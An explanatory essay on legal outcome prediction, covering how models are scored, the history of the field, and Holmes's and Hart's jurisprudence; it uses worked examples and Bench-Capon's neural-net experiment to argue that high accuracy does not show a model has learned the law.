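# Does accuracy in predicting past legal decisions show that a model has learned the law?

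## How legal decisions are predicted and how predictions are scored

Legal outcome prediction, often called legal judgment prediction, is the use of a model to say how a court or agency decided, or will decide, a case. The model is usually a computer program fitted to past decisions. Its developers supply descriptions of old cases and their results, and a fitting procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match those results fairly well. The idea is more than sixty years old, but most of the work is recent. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers published between 2014 and August 2023, 78 of them on Chinese courts. Many papers report scores above 90 per cent.

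### From a dispute to a data point

In an invented case, a prisoner believes that the state has kept him in a cell so overcrowded that it amounts to inhuman treatment, which Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids. He loses in the national courts and applies to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. His application contains his arguments and his account of the facts, and the national judgments contain another account. If the Court takes the complaint forward, it may publish a short summary based on what he submitted. The government then replies and disputes part of his story. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) treats this contest, in which each argument for the claimant meets a counterargument, as basic to law, and says that in systems of precedent earlier judgments bind the judges who must choose between the two sides. The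 Strasbourg judges finally publish a judgment setting out the facts as they see them, their legal reasoning and the result.

A researcher turns all this into one data point with an input and a label. The label is the result reduced to a category, here "violation" or "no violation". For Chinese criminal cases, the labels may be the applicable articles of the law, the charge, the fine and the length of the prison term. Labelling also involves less obvious choices, such as what to do with a case that the parties settled. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) uses cases from the Strasbourg court to show that the way researchers construct labels affects how the trained model behaves.

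The input could be any document in the prisoner's file, but most researchers use the facts section of the final judgment, because courts publish judgments and seldom publish the parties' submissions. Judges write that section once they know how they will decide. Medvedeva and McBride found that only 12 of the 171 papers they reviewed used data suitable for predicting a decision in advance. Predicting a decision using only what was available beforehand is called outcome forecasting.

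A researcher with 1,000 labelled cases might fit a model to 800 of them, the training set, and keep the other 200 as a test set. The researcher then gives the model the test cases without their labels and compares its answers with what the court decided. Testing on separate cases guards against memorisation, since a program that merely stored the training cases would score perfectly on them but might do badly on new ones. Splitting by date, with the newest cases in the test set, is closer to a lawyer's position than splitting at random, because a lawyer predicts new cases from past ones. The separation is harder to guarantee with a large language model, because its developer may have trained it on web text that includes the test judgments.

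### Three kinds of model

The oldest kind of model uses coded features, which are facts that a person finds in each case and records as numbers. De Mulder and Combrink-Kuiters (1996) did this in Rotterdam with the texts of earlier verdicts to find out which facts matter most, how much and in which direction. A simple version gives every feature a weight and adds up the weights that apply to a case. Suppose the weights for prison cases are +2.0 if the prisoner had less than three square metres of space, +0.7 if the stay lasted more than a year and −1.5 if prisoners could leave their cells during the day, with a starting value of −1.0. The prisoner above had too little space for two years and could not leave the cell, so his sum is 2.0 + 0.7 − 1.0 = 1.7. The formula 1/(1 + e^−s) turns a sum s into a probability, here about 0.85, so the model predicts a violation.

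More elaborate versions replace the sum with, for example, a random forest, which pools the votes of many small decision trees. The features need not be legal factors, that is, facts that the applicable law treats as reasons for one outcome. The judge's name can be given a weight just as floor space can. Coding the cases takes a lot of work, however. The US Supreme Court is a favourite subject partly because experts have already coded its cases on 240 variables, and few other courts have comparable data.

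Text classifiers skip the coding. The simplest ones count the words and short word sequences in each document and weight those counts much as the first kind of model weights facts. "Square metres" may get a positive weight, and so may a phrase with no legal meaning. Newer classifiers use neural networks such as BERT, a language model from Google that represents each word according to the words around it. BERT can take in only a few hundred words at once, so researchers use hierarchical versions that process a long judgment in pieces and combine the results. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues (2021) describe the output of such systems as "pattern-based guesses" from the words in a case, and they stress that predicting a judgment is a very different task from deciding one.

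Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, need no special training to answer a user who describes a case and asks about it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) prints a typical template, which tells the model to analyse how a US, English or Irish court should decide, then supplies the facts and a summary of the legal issue. Asking how a court should decide is different from asking how it will, but a researcher who checks the answers against the recorded outcome will score both in the same way. Developers can also fine-tune a language model, which means continuing its training on past cases and their results. *LawLLM* (2024) describes one model for US law that finds similar cases, recommends precedents and predicts judgments. Researchers have also tried groups of cooperating models, according to *LexPilot* (2026), which cautions that these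 methods generally assume a professional has already written up the facts. A tenant's first, muddled account of a dispute with a landlord is much harder to work from.

### What the scores mean

Accuracy is the share of test cases whose outcome the model predicts correctly. Newspapers and sales brochures quote this figure, but on its own it can mean almost nothing. If a tribunal hears 100 claims and rejects 80, a program that ignores the file and always predicts rejection will be right 80 times. The table compares this program with a second one that uses the text of each claim. All the numbers are invented.

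| | Always "fails" | Uses the text of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Failed claims predicted correctly (of 80) | 80 | 68 |
| Successful claims predicted correctly (of 20) | 0 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| F1 for failed claims | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| F1 for successful claims | 0 | 0.55 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

Both programs have the same accuracy, but only the second can identify claims that will succeed. The other rows of the table show this difference using precision and recall, which a researcher calculates separately for each outcome. Precision is the share of the model's predictions of an outcome that are right. Recall is the share of the cases with that outcome that the model identifies. The second program predicted success 24 times and was right 12 times, so its precision for successful claims is 0.5. It identified 12 of the 20 successful claims, so its recall is 0.6. F1 combines the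 two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.55. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all outcomes, so the 20 successful claims count for as much as the 80 failures.

Some papers instead report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The second program would get 0.42. On any measure, a single score can hide poor performance on one type of outcome. *On the Role of Negative Precedent* reports that outcome prediction models still have much room for improvement on negative outcomes, where the court rejects a claim.

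The program that always answers "fails" is a baseline, a simple rule that ignores the content of the case. An accuracy of 80 per cent would be impressive at a court where claimants win half the time, but at the invented tribunal the baseline also reaches 80 per cent. A macro-F1 above the baseline's shows that the model has found something in the input that correlates with the outcome, but it doesn't show what the model has found.

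### From edge-notched cards to language models

The political scientist Fred Kort made one of the first attempts to predict legal decisions in 1957. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) describes how Kort derived numerical values for the factual elements of some decided Supreme Court cases and used them to predict the remaining cases in the same area. He did not use the Court's stated reasoning.

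Reed Lawlor, a patent attorney, brought the idea to practising lawyers in a 1963 article in the *American Bar Association Journal*. Harris's *Judicial Decision Making and Computers* (1967) quotes Lawlor's account of the method. Lawlor collected the cases on a single issue and worked out a "personal equation" for each judge, a logical formula linking the facts of a case to that judge's vote. The formula was meant to describe what the judge would do with a new set of facts, "not why he will do it". The work took him about 150 hours by hand with edge-notched cards, and he automated it in 1963.

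Lawlor's best-known success was *Gideon v. Wainwright*, the 1963 decision that gave poor defendants in state courts a right to a lawyer and overruled *Betts v. Brady*. According to the political scientist Glendon Schubert, whom Harris also quotes, a method based only on the Court's past outcomes would have got *Gideon* wrong. Lawlor got it right by switching to the voting records of the justices who were going to hear the case, though he expected a vote of five to four and the Court was unanimous. One of the field's first successes therefore came from knowing who would decide the case, when precedent pointed the other way.

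Political scientists continued this statistical work. Also in 1963, Stuart Nagel compared three standard techniques on 149 civil liberties cases, with one punched card per case. His later *Using Microcomputers and P/G% to Predict Court Cases* presented a program that searches for a decision rule consistent with every prior case, on the theory that such a rule is most likely to predict future ones. In the 1980s Jeffrey Segal modelled the Supreme Court's search-and-seizure cases with variables a lawyer would recognise, such as the justification for the search and the nature of the intrusion. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) used a random forest to predict two centuries of decisions, each from only the information available before it.

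According to McBride's *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, machine learning was first used to predict judgments in 1974, when Ejan Mackaay and Pierre Robillard applied the nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the past cases most like the new one and predicts the outcome they had. In the 1990s, researchers applied neural networks to construction disputes. Text became the usual input after 2016, when Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights from word sequences in its judgments. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) describes later work, including BERT-type models applied to a larger collection of that court's cases in 2019 and a multilingual Swiss benchmark in 2021. Nearly all of this work predicts how a case ends, but *From Arraignment to Resolution* tries to predict the next step in a case that is still under way.

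### Who wants predictions

People with a dispute want to know whether it is worth pursuing. Westermann (2023) reports that the public had used JusticeBot, a free tool for landlord and tenant problems, more than 17,000 times. This is evidence of demand for legal help, and a forecast would be one form of that help. Such a user will naturally compare a score of 90 per cent with the record of a good lawyer, who forecasts by knowing the law. The comparison is too generous to the model in one respect because, as Medvedeva and McBride point out, lawyers rarely just answer "win or lose". They also warn that a court may not accept the client's version of events, or that the law may change.

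Litigation funders pay for a lawsuit in return for a share of the award. They need to know the odds of winning, and a model based only on which judges are generous would be enough for that. But funders usually get the odds by paying lawyers to assess the merits of a claim, so people may mistake an accurate forecast for an assessment of the merits.

Prediction appeals to courts as a way to make decisions more consistent. *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Bex and Prakken, 2021) examines the claim that predictors would help judges treat like cases alike. It notes that some people also propose a "monitor" that shows a judge the rational decision in the light of similar cases. That proposal makes sense only if the pattern in past decisions is a legal one. McBride also cites the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice,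 which reported that private firms increasingly press public officials to adopt such tools.

Scholars want to explain decisions as well as predict them. The law professor Irving Kayton argued in 1964 that if computers ever predicted decisions better than people do, the real achievement would be isolating the factors that make up "the viscera of the judicial decision-making process". On this view, a good prediction is a discovery about how judges decide, and Kayton's argument would hold whether or not the law recognises those factors. Computer scientists infer ability from benchmark scores, as they do for translation or image recognition, and McBride records people who cite scores above 90 per cent as evidence that machines already reason about law. McBride replies that accurate output is no evidence that a machine reasoned, even on a task for which humans need reasoning.

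When a model predicts past legal decisions accurately, has it learned the law or some other pattern that correlates with the outcomes? If the score alone cannot answer this, what evidence could?

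## What it would mean for a model to capture legal regularity

Suppose a housing statute gives tenants 90 days after moving out to claim back a deposit. A tenant without a lawyer files on day 97. The landlord clearly owes the money, but the claim is late, so Judge Ames dismisses it. Three programs predicted the dismissal. The date program compares the filing date with the deadline. The lawyer program checks whether the tenant has a lawyer, because in past cases tenants who filed late tended not to have one. The judge program uses only the fact that Judge Ames rejects 85 per cent of tenants' claims.

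The programs would score the same on this case, but their answers would differ from each other if one fact changed and everything else stayed the same.

| | Correct result in law | Date program | Lawyer program | Judge program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual case | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Tenant files on day 80 | succeeds | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Tenant hires a lawyer on day 97 | fails | fails | succeeds | fails |
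| Case goes to a more generous judge | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |

All three programs agree with the actual outcome, and an accuracy score measures only that agreement. The date program is also sensitive to the legal factor that produced the outcome. Its prediction changes when the filing date crosses the deadline but not when the lawyer or the judge changes.

Even the date program may not use the deadline rule as a reason. Suppose its developer fitted it to past cases, and the legislature later extended the deadline to 120 days. A lawyer who read the amendment would know that a claim filed on day 97 is now in time. The program would keep predicting that such a claim fails until someone refitted it to new decisions, because it contains only a cutoff of about 90 days taken from past outcomes. To use the rule as a reason, a model would have to derive its answer from the rule itself,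 so that the answer changes when the rule does, and give the rule as its justification.

### Law as prophecy

How much these differences matter depends on what law is, and one famous answer makes them look unimportant. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that the object of legal study is prediction. Courts command the force of the state, and people pay lawyers to tell them when they risk facing it. For Holmes, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make someone suffer for doing or omitting certain things, and the law consists of "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact".

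Holmes recommended looking at law as a bad man would, someone who cares nothing for his neighbours' morals but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. To him, the duty to keep a contract means only that he must pay damages if he breaks it. Someone who wrongfully takes another's property and cannot return it pays its fair value, as does someone who takes it lawfully under a compulsory purchase statute, so the bad man sees no difference between the two. He would see no difference between the three programs either, as long as they were right about his case. The tenant with the late claim wants to know whether to pay the filing fee, and each program gives her the correct advice. On this view, an accurate predictor has already learned the law, because there is nothing more to the law than what it predicts.

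The theory is strongest where official rules differ from actual results. In Holmes's day, judges told juries that an employer was not liable to an injured worker unless the employer had been negligent, yet juries generally found for the worker if the case reached them. An employer who knew only the rule would have set aside too little money. *What Is a Realist Theory of Law?* (Leiter, 2020) gives the modern example of posted speed limits, which drivers know are enforced only against people driving well over them. A model fitted to traffic fines would find the speed at which fines actually begin. Holmes also doubted that judges' stated reasoning does much to determine results. "You can give any conclusion a logical form," he wrote, and he thought that form hid a judgment, often unconscious, about which social interests matter more. If he was right, a program that uses the results without the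 reasoning may not be missing much.

But Holmes defined a duty by what will happen if a person does or omits something, and people often consult lawyers while they can still choose. A tenant who asks on day 85 whether she can wait another week needs to know that the answer changes after day 90. The lawyer program and the judge program give her the same prediction whether she acts on day 85 or day 92. So even on the prediction theory, a model has learned the law only if it predicts correctly for what a client might do as well as for what past litigants did.

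Holmes expected these predictions to take the form of general propositions, few enough for a student to master in a reasonable time. His lawyer does not mention that the client wore a white hat when he made the contract, because the court will act the same way whatever was on his head. Taken strictly, this test makes a fact legally relevant only if it affects what the court does. If Judge Ames did rule against people in white hats, the hat would be relevant. Holmes also said that the future of legal study belonged to "the man of statistics and the master of economics". He was complaining about rules that survive only because they were laid down in the time of Henry IV, and he wanted lawyers to ask what purposes such rules serve, so the remark is less of a forecast of machine learning than it can sound.

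### The observer and the judge

In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart imagined an observer who watches a society from outside and records only regularities of behaviour, including the punishments that follow certain acts. In time he can predict punishment fairly well and live in the society without getting into trouble. He treats a red traffic light as a sign that the traffic will very probably stop, while drivers treat it as a reason to stop and to criticise anyone who doesn't. Hart called the drivers' view the internal point of view, the view of people who accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct and other people's. The observer's records leave this view out, however well he predicts, and a model fitted only to outcomes is in the same position.

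Hart also made a simpler objection: if "he had an obligation" meant "he was likely to suffer for disobeying", it would be a contradiction to say that a man had an obligation to report for military service but ran no risk because he had bribed the court. Yet people say such things and understand each other. If the tenant bribes Judge Ames, a well-informed predictor will forecast that the tenant wins, even though her claim is still out of time.

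The strongest objection to the prediction theory concerns the judge. In the first chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart observed that a judge who punishes an offender takes the rule as a guide and its breach as the justification for the punishment. The rule may also help a spectator predict the punishment, but that is irrelevant to the judge's purposes.

1. Assume that "the law bars this claim" means "the court will dismiss this claim".
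2. Judge Ames has to rule on the late claim, and she wants to know whether the law bars it.
3. The court is Judge Ames. On the assumption, then, her question means "Will I dismiss this claim?"
4. She cannot look up the answer, because it depends on what she is about to decide. If she predicts dismissal and dismisses the claim, her prediction comes true. If she predicts that the claim will succeed and allows it, that prediction comes true as well.
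5. Since she can make either prediction come true, neither gives her a reason to prefer one ruling to the other.
6. A judge who asks what the law is wants such a reason. Her question therefore cannot mean what the assumption makes it mean, and the assumption is false, at least when a judge is the one asking.

Judge Ames has a dismissal rate of 85 per cent, so an onlooker could reasonably predict that she will dismiss this claim. She could consult the same record, but it gives her no reason to dismiss the claim unless she thinks the earlier dismissals were right, and to check that she has to go back to the statute. She might want a forecast to check her consistency, a use that Bex and Prakken examine, but then her reason is the duty to treat like cases alike.

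A cleverer answer is that the judge is predicting what a higher court would do. Michael Green's notes for a 2014 philosophy class at Pomona College, *Legal realism*, credit one student with this suggestion and another with the reply that it leaves the highest court with nothing to predict. Trial judges may well think about the risk of reversal, but the judges who would reverse them need some basis other than a forecast for their decisions.

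Some sceptics answer that the law is whatever the highest court says it is. In a later chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart compared such a court to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's rulings are final, but the scoring rule still applies, and a scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has made a mistake, even though the run counts. Hart contrasted this with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so players can only predict the scorer's rulings. A developer could fit a model to the rulings in either game, and in ordinary cricket the model would pick up both the scoring rule and any mistakes the scorer regularly made.

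### Prediction as evidence

These arguments are against the claim that law *is* prediction. Successful prediction could still be evidence that someone knows the law, and Hart's own account suggests that it often is. He wrote that predicting a court is often like predicting that chess players will move the bishop diagonally. The prediction is reliable because the players accept the rule. He also granted that rules have an "open texture", a margin where their application is uncertain, and that a guarded prediction there is often the best answer anyone can give a client who asks what the law is.

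Inferring from good predictions that a model tracks the rule is riskier. The date program and the lawyer program both predict well because judges apply the deadline. The lawyer program succeeds because tenants without lawyers lose on the deadline. A high score therefore supports the claim that a model tracks the rule only to the extent that models that don't track it would have scored lower.

Legal realism, the movement that developed Holmes's ideas in the United States in the 1920s and 1930s, complicates the inference further. Leiter (1997) argues in *Rethinking Legal Realism* that Hart misread the realists as defining the concept of law, when they were trying to explain decisions. On Leiter's own version of realism, legal reasons limit the results a judge can reach, but in some cases they would justify more than one. Something other than legal reasons must then settle the decision, and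 realists want to know what it is. The American realists thought these cases arose mainly on appeal. Critics often describe realism as the belief that judges do as they like, and Leiter quotes a typical misdescription of this kind from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which judges follow their political or moral tastes and then choose a rule as a rationalisation.

This programme must distinguish legal from non-legal reasons, since nobody can say that legal reasons failed to settle a case without knowing which reasons were legal. For this reason, Leiter (2009), in *Realism, Hard Positivism, and Conceptual Analysis*, calls the American realists "tacit legal positivists". They identified law mainly by its pedigree, such as enactment by a legislature or a ruling by an earlier court.

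If Leiter is right, whether a high score suggests that a model has learned the law depends on the court. The statute settles what should happen to a deposit claim filed on day 97, so a model that has captured the deadline should get nearly all such cases right. In a hard appeal, the legal reasons leave the result open, and a model that predicts nearly all hard appeals must be picking up something besides those reasons.

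### The charge of behaviourism

Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, apply an objection much like Hart's to outcome prediction. "Behaviorism" refers to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose model of the mind they describe as a black box that transforms inputs into outputs. They compare predicting judges with predicting storms. A program with records of 10,000 past storm clouds over Lake Ontario may forecast the next one's path better than a trained meteorologist who lacks the records, without understanding the atmosphere. They object that prediction models treat a judge like another cloud and leave out persuasion.

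Pasquale and Cashwell's main example is the 2016 study of the Strasbourg court by Aletras and colleagues, which reported an average accuracy of 79 per cent. The program took the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words, grouped those that appeared in similar contexts, and used the results to separate violations from non-violations. Pasquale and Cashwell call this way of sorting text legally meaningless. The most predictive group of words for Article 8, which protects private and family life, prominently included "son", "body", "result" and "russian". Pasquale and Cashwell accept that words such as "burial" and "died" might properly point to a violation, but they find no explanation of why "result" should. They warn that if the court used such a program to decide which applications to hear first, it might favour sons over daughters and Russians over Poles. The study also suggests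 that its results bear on legal realism because the facts of a case strongly affect the decision. Pasquale and Cashwell are unimpressed by this too, since a court that ignored the facts would be lawless.

They also imagine researchers recording everything about the judges' lives, down to the size of their shirt buttons and the calories in their breakfasts. With enough measurements, some irrelevant cluster might raise accuracy from the 50 per cent of random guessing to 79 per cent. As a point about coincidence, this is weaker than it looks, because chance matches do not carry over to separate test cases, where accuracy would fall back to about 50 per cent. (Researchers who try many versions and report only the best test score can still fool themselves.) If button size kept predicting new cases, it would probably be because it identified the judge. The program would then have found a real pattern,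 but one to which the law attaches no weight. The lawyer program has the same fault, and more test data from the same tribunal would not fix it.

Using behaviour as evidence does not make anyone a behaviourist, and this is the best answer to the wider charge. Leiter traces the collapse of Skinner's approach in psychology from Noam Chomsky's critique of 1959 to the rise of the cognitive sciences, and scientific explanations of human conduct now refer freely to mental states. Researchers can predict outcomes without denying that judges have reasons. Pasquale and Cashwell themselves treat prediction as evidence of how judges decide when they allow that an analyst might reveal legally irrelevant details that correlate with decisions and perhaps drive them. Instead of word counts, a model can also use facts that lawyers have coded because the law makes them relevant, as Segal's model of search-and-seizure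 cases did.

Hart's own test for following a rule relies on behaviour too. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* he asked how an adult's move in chess differs from that of a baby who happens to push the piece to the right place. Experienced players often move without thinking of the rule, but they would cite it if challenged, acknowledge it on other occasions, and criticise players who break it. An investigator can check for all of this. Hart admitted that such checks are fallible, because a judge could decide every case on a hunch and pick a suitable rule afterwards, but he did not think them hopeless.

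A program that outputs only "violation" or "no violation" can satisfy very little of this test. An investigator can change the facts and see whether the output changes, but the program never cites a rule or criticises a ruling. Language models can do both, and some researchers prompt them to set out predictions as legal syllogisms. McBride denies that the result is legal reasoning, because the text comes from statistical patterns and the model does not look up the law or reflect on what justice demands. McBride relies partly on the poor record of earlier machine learning systems on tasks that people solve by analogy, which is a weak guide to current systems. The rest of the argument is about process, so better answers from a model would not rebut it. Hart's test is easier to apply because it depends on what a player does before and after the move and would do if challenged.

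### Legal and non-legal regularity

To interpret an accuracy score, it is useful to distinguish legal from non-legal regularities. A legal regularity is a pattern in decisions that exists because deciders apply legal rules, precedents or legally relevant factors. A non-legal regularity comes from something the law does not treat as a reason, such as who the judge is. Late claims fail because judges apply the deadline, so their failure is a legal regularity. Claims by tenants without lawyers also fail more often, partly because these tenants are more likely to miss the deadline. Judges are not responding to the absence of a lawyer, so this pattern does not count as a legal regularity, though it is a by-product of one.

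A model captures a legal regularity when its predictions depend on the legal factors in the same way that the law makes the outcome depend on them. This standard is stricter than agreement with outcomes, but it does not require the model to use the rule as a reason. The fitted date program meets this standard until the legislature changes the deadline.

Political scientists who study how much law and ideology each influence judges' votes have to make a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy*, they generally count statutes and earlier holdings as law, and sometimes the methods judges use to interpret them. A judge's commitment to the Republican Party platform does not count as law, because no existing theory of law treats it as a legal norm.

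It is harder to say whether an unwritten practice counts as a legal regularity. Suppose the statutory deadline is 90 days, but the housing tribunal has for years accepted claims up to three days late, though no statute or judgment allows it. A model fitted to its decisions would put the deadline at 93 days, while a lawyer relying on the statute would wrongly expect the tribunal to reject a claim on day 92. Hart distinguishes habits from rules. Everyone in a group may go to the cinema every week without any rule that they must, whereas in the England he described there was a rule that men must take off their hats in church. If the tribunal's judges would criticise a colleague for rejecting a claim on day 92, they treat the three extra days as a standard, and the pattern is a legal one despite the statute. Courts have acquired powers in a comparable way. In Hart's example, *Rex v. Taylor*,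 the English Court of Criminal Appeal held that its own precedents did not bind it where a person's liberty was at stake. Its authority to decide this had been an open question, and the ruling was later accepted as law in practice.

If the tribunal's clerks just fail to check dates closely, the three days of leniency are a habit. The list of outcomes would be the same either way, so a model fitted to it could not show which explanation was true. An investigator would have to find out how the judges explain the practice and how they react when someone departs from it. If only tenants from the better parts of town received the leniency, that would be a non-legal regularity, unless some rule made the address relevant.

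A judge's consistent theory of interpretation raises a different difficulty. Suppose a tenant's ninety-day filing deadline falls on a Sunday, when the tribunal is closed, and the tenant files on Monday. Judge Ames reads every statute by its exact words and dismisses the claim. Her colleague Judge Brook reads statutes by their purpose and allows it. The judge's name now predicts the result even though it is not a legal factor, yet both judges are applying the statute. Leiter counts an interpretation as legitimate if other legal actors, especially judges, in fact accept it. By that standard both readings can be legal reasons, and the pattern in Judge Ames's rulings is legal as long as her colleagues regard her method as proper and she is equally strict with landlords. Her reason for preferring that method to Judge Brook's, however, may well be political.

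The judge program misses all of this, because it has Judge Ames's name and her record of ruling against tenants but not her method. If a landlord in her court files a counterclaim one day late, the program will predict that the tenant will lose, but Judge Ames will dismiss the counterclaim.

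## The argument from accuracy, and why a wrong rule can score 99 per cent

Suppose a developer fits a model to the housing tribunal's past decisions, finds that it predicts 99 per cent of the test cases correctly, and concludes that it has learned housing law. The score alone does not support that conclusion. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The model forecast the decisions. It did not read them in an input that already revealed the outcome.
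2. Its score beats the baselines, which ignore the case.
3. What lifts the score above the baselines is legal regularity, not non-legal regularity such as the identity of the judge.
4. The past decisions are a fair record of the law.
5. The model has the legal rule and not a stand-in rule, meaning a rule that agrees with the legal rule on nearly all recorded cases and departs from it on others.

If all five are true, it is fair to say that the model has learned that part of the law.

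Each premise excludes a different explanation of the score. If the files contained a clerk's note reading "out of time", the model may have copied the tribunal's answer. If the tribunal rejects 99 claims in every 100, a program that always predicts rejection would also score 99 per cent. If Judge Ames hears most of the claims, the model may be using little more than her name. If the tribunal has misread the statute for years, the model may have learned the same misreading. And if no tenant in the record filed on day 89 or day 90, a program with a cutoff at day 88 would match every decision and still be wrong about the next tenant who files on day 89.

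The fifth premise, about stand-in rules, is almost the same as the conclusion. An investigator who could look inside a model and see the legal rule there would not need the score or the other four premises. Usually nobody can do that, so people rely on the score, which is evidence about law only if the first four premises are true. Even then, the score may not be enough to establish the fifth.

### What a score is evidence for

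Bayes' theorem, a basic result of probability theory, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should shift someone's confidence between two rival hypotheses. In its odds form it reads:

P(L given E) / P(R given E) = P(L) / P(R) × P(E given L) / P(E given R)

L is the hypothesis that the model has learned the law, R is a rival hypothesis and E is the score. The left side gives the odds of L against R after the score is known, and P(L) / P(R) gives the odds beforehand. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) describes it as how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than the other.

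Suppose every tenant in the tribunal's records who filed late had no lawyer, and every tenant who filed on time had one. The date program and the lawyer program would then make identical predictions on every recorded case. They would always get the same score, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who initially thought a model was three times as likely to be using the lawyer as the date should still think so after it scores 100 per cent.

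According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, which it can do only when the evidence is more probable under some hypotheses than others. A high score may therefore be overwhelming evidence against one rival hypothesis and no evidence against another. A model that had learned nothing would almost never predict 99 per cent of evenly balanced cases correctly, but a model that had learned a good stand-in for the legal rule would do so routinely.

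### A benefit with six conditions

A simple calculation shows how accurate a stand-in rule can be. In this example, an agency must pay a benefit to claimants who meet all six conditions and refuse everyone else. Half of the past claimants were eligible, and each of the others failed a random set of one or more conditions. There are 2^6 − 1 = 63 such sets, all equally common.

Suppose a model applies five of the conditions perfectly and ignores the sixth, say a minimum age. Most claimants who are too young also fail another condition, so the model still rejects them. It is wrong only about claimants who fail the age condition alone, which is 1 of the 63 ways to be ineligible. Since half of all claims are eligible, that is 1 claim in 126, and the model's accuracy is 125/126, or 99.2 per cent. A model that ignores two conditions is wrong about claimants who fail one or both of them and no others,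 which covers 3 of the 63 ways. In general, a model that ignores k conditions has an accuracy of 1 − (2^k − 1)/126.

| Conditions ignored | Ways of being ineligible that the model misses (of 63) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 99.2% |
| 2 | 3 | 97.6% |
| 3 | 7 | 94.4% |
| 4 | 15 | 88.1% |
| 5 | 31 | 75.4% |
| 6 | 63 | 50% |

A model that has only three of the six conditions would still score above 90 per cent. Macro-F1 does not reveal such errors either. For the model without the age condition it is also 0.992, because macro-F1 gives rare outcomes as much weight as common ones, and here both outcomes are common. Only a particular reason for one of them is rare. But the model without the age condition is always wrong about claimants who are too young and meet every other condition. It would wrongly advise a 50-year-old to apply when age is the only condition she fails.

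Mistakes in real records make the stand-in even harder to detect. Suppose officials decide 3 per cent of claims wrongly at random. The full legal rule would then match 97 per cent of the decisions on average, and the rule without the age condition about 96.3 per cent. If a model matches 194 of 200 test decisions, that result is about 10^48 times as probable under the full rule as under coin-tossing, but only about 1.2 times as probable as under the rule without the age condition. An investigator who began with even odds between the two rules should move only to about six to five in favour of the full rule.

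A larger test would help, but errors in the record limit how much. If the record had no errors, a perfect score on 2,000 claims would practically rule out the stand-in, which would have about one chance in eight million of achieving it. If the record does have errors, the investigator has to know how common they are to tell the two rules apart. A score of 96.3 per cent on a million claims fits the rule without the age condition if officials err 3 per cent of the time, and fits the full rule equally well if they err 3.7 per cent of the time.

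### An invented benefit and three neural nets

The calculation assumes a model with a gap in its rules. The computer scientist Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, tested whether training produces such models, using a benefit much like the one above. He invented the rules so that he could check what the program had learned, which he could not have done with a real and poorly understood area of law. The benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. The claimant must have reached pensionable age (60 for women, 65 for men), have paid contributions in four of the last five years, be the patient's spouse, not be absent from the United Kingdom and have no more than £3,000 in capital. The claimant must also live within 50 miles of the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, and beyond 50 miles if the spouse is an out-patient.

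Bench-Capon trained three neural nets on 2,400 computer-generated claims, half of them eligible. Each claim listed 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant "noise" facts. A neural net passes its inputs through one or more hidden layers of connected units, and his nets had one, two and three hidden layers.

This design makes the first four premises true. The input holds only facts about the claimant and nothing written after a decision. Always giving the same answer scores 50 per cent. There is no judge whose habits a net could pick up, and the noise facts cannot help it on fresh claims. The generating program applied the six conditions without error, so the record reflects the law perfectly. If a net still fails to learn the law, the false premise must be the one that says it has the legal rule and not a stand-in.

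On 2,000 new claims, the nets scored 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 per cent. Bench-Capon then built claims that met every condition except perhaps the age condition, and varied the claimant's age from 0 to 100 for each sex. The output should have jumped from 0 to 1 at age 60 for women and 65 for men. In the nets with one and two hidden layers it stayed near 1 at every age, so those nets would have paid the benefit to a child. The net with three hidden layers, which had the lowest score, did respond to age and sex, but its threshold was far too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five. When the distance condition was tested, the output of all three nets stayed flat near 1. The nets had therefore scored about 99 per cent after learning practically nothing of the distance condition and little or nothing of the age condition.

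Bench-Capon explained the scores with arithmetic close to that of the previous example. He assumed that each ineligible claimant always failed one chosen condition and had a 50 per cent chance of failing each of the others. On that assumption, a net that used only one condition would catch 58.3 per cent of the ineligible claims, and a net that used two would catch 83.3 per cent. A net that used four would miss 25 claims in 2,400, an accuracy of about 98.95 per cent. That accuracy is a little higher than the 97.6 per cent in the table because his claimants tended to fail more conditions at once.

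To check the explanation, he ran the nets on claims in which every ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition. Accuracy fell to between 72 and 77 per cent. If half of these claims were eligible, as in his training data, a net that ignored two conditions and applied the other four perfectly would have scored about 83 per cent. The nets therefore probably misapplied some of the other four conditions too, which could not be detected from their 99 per cent scores.

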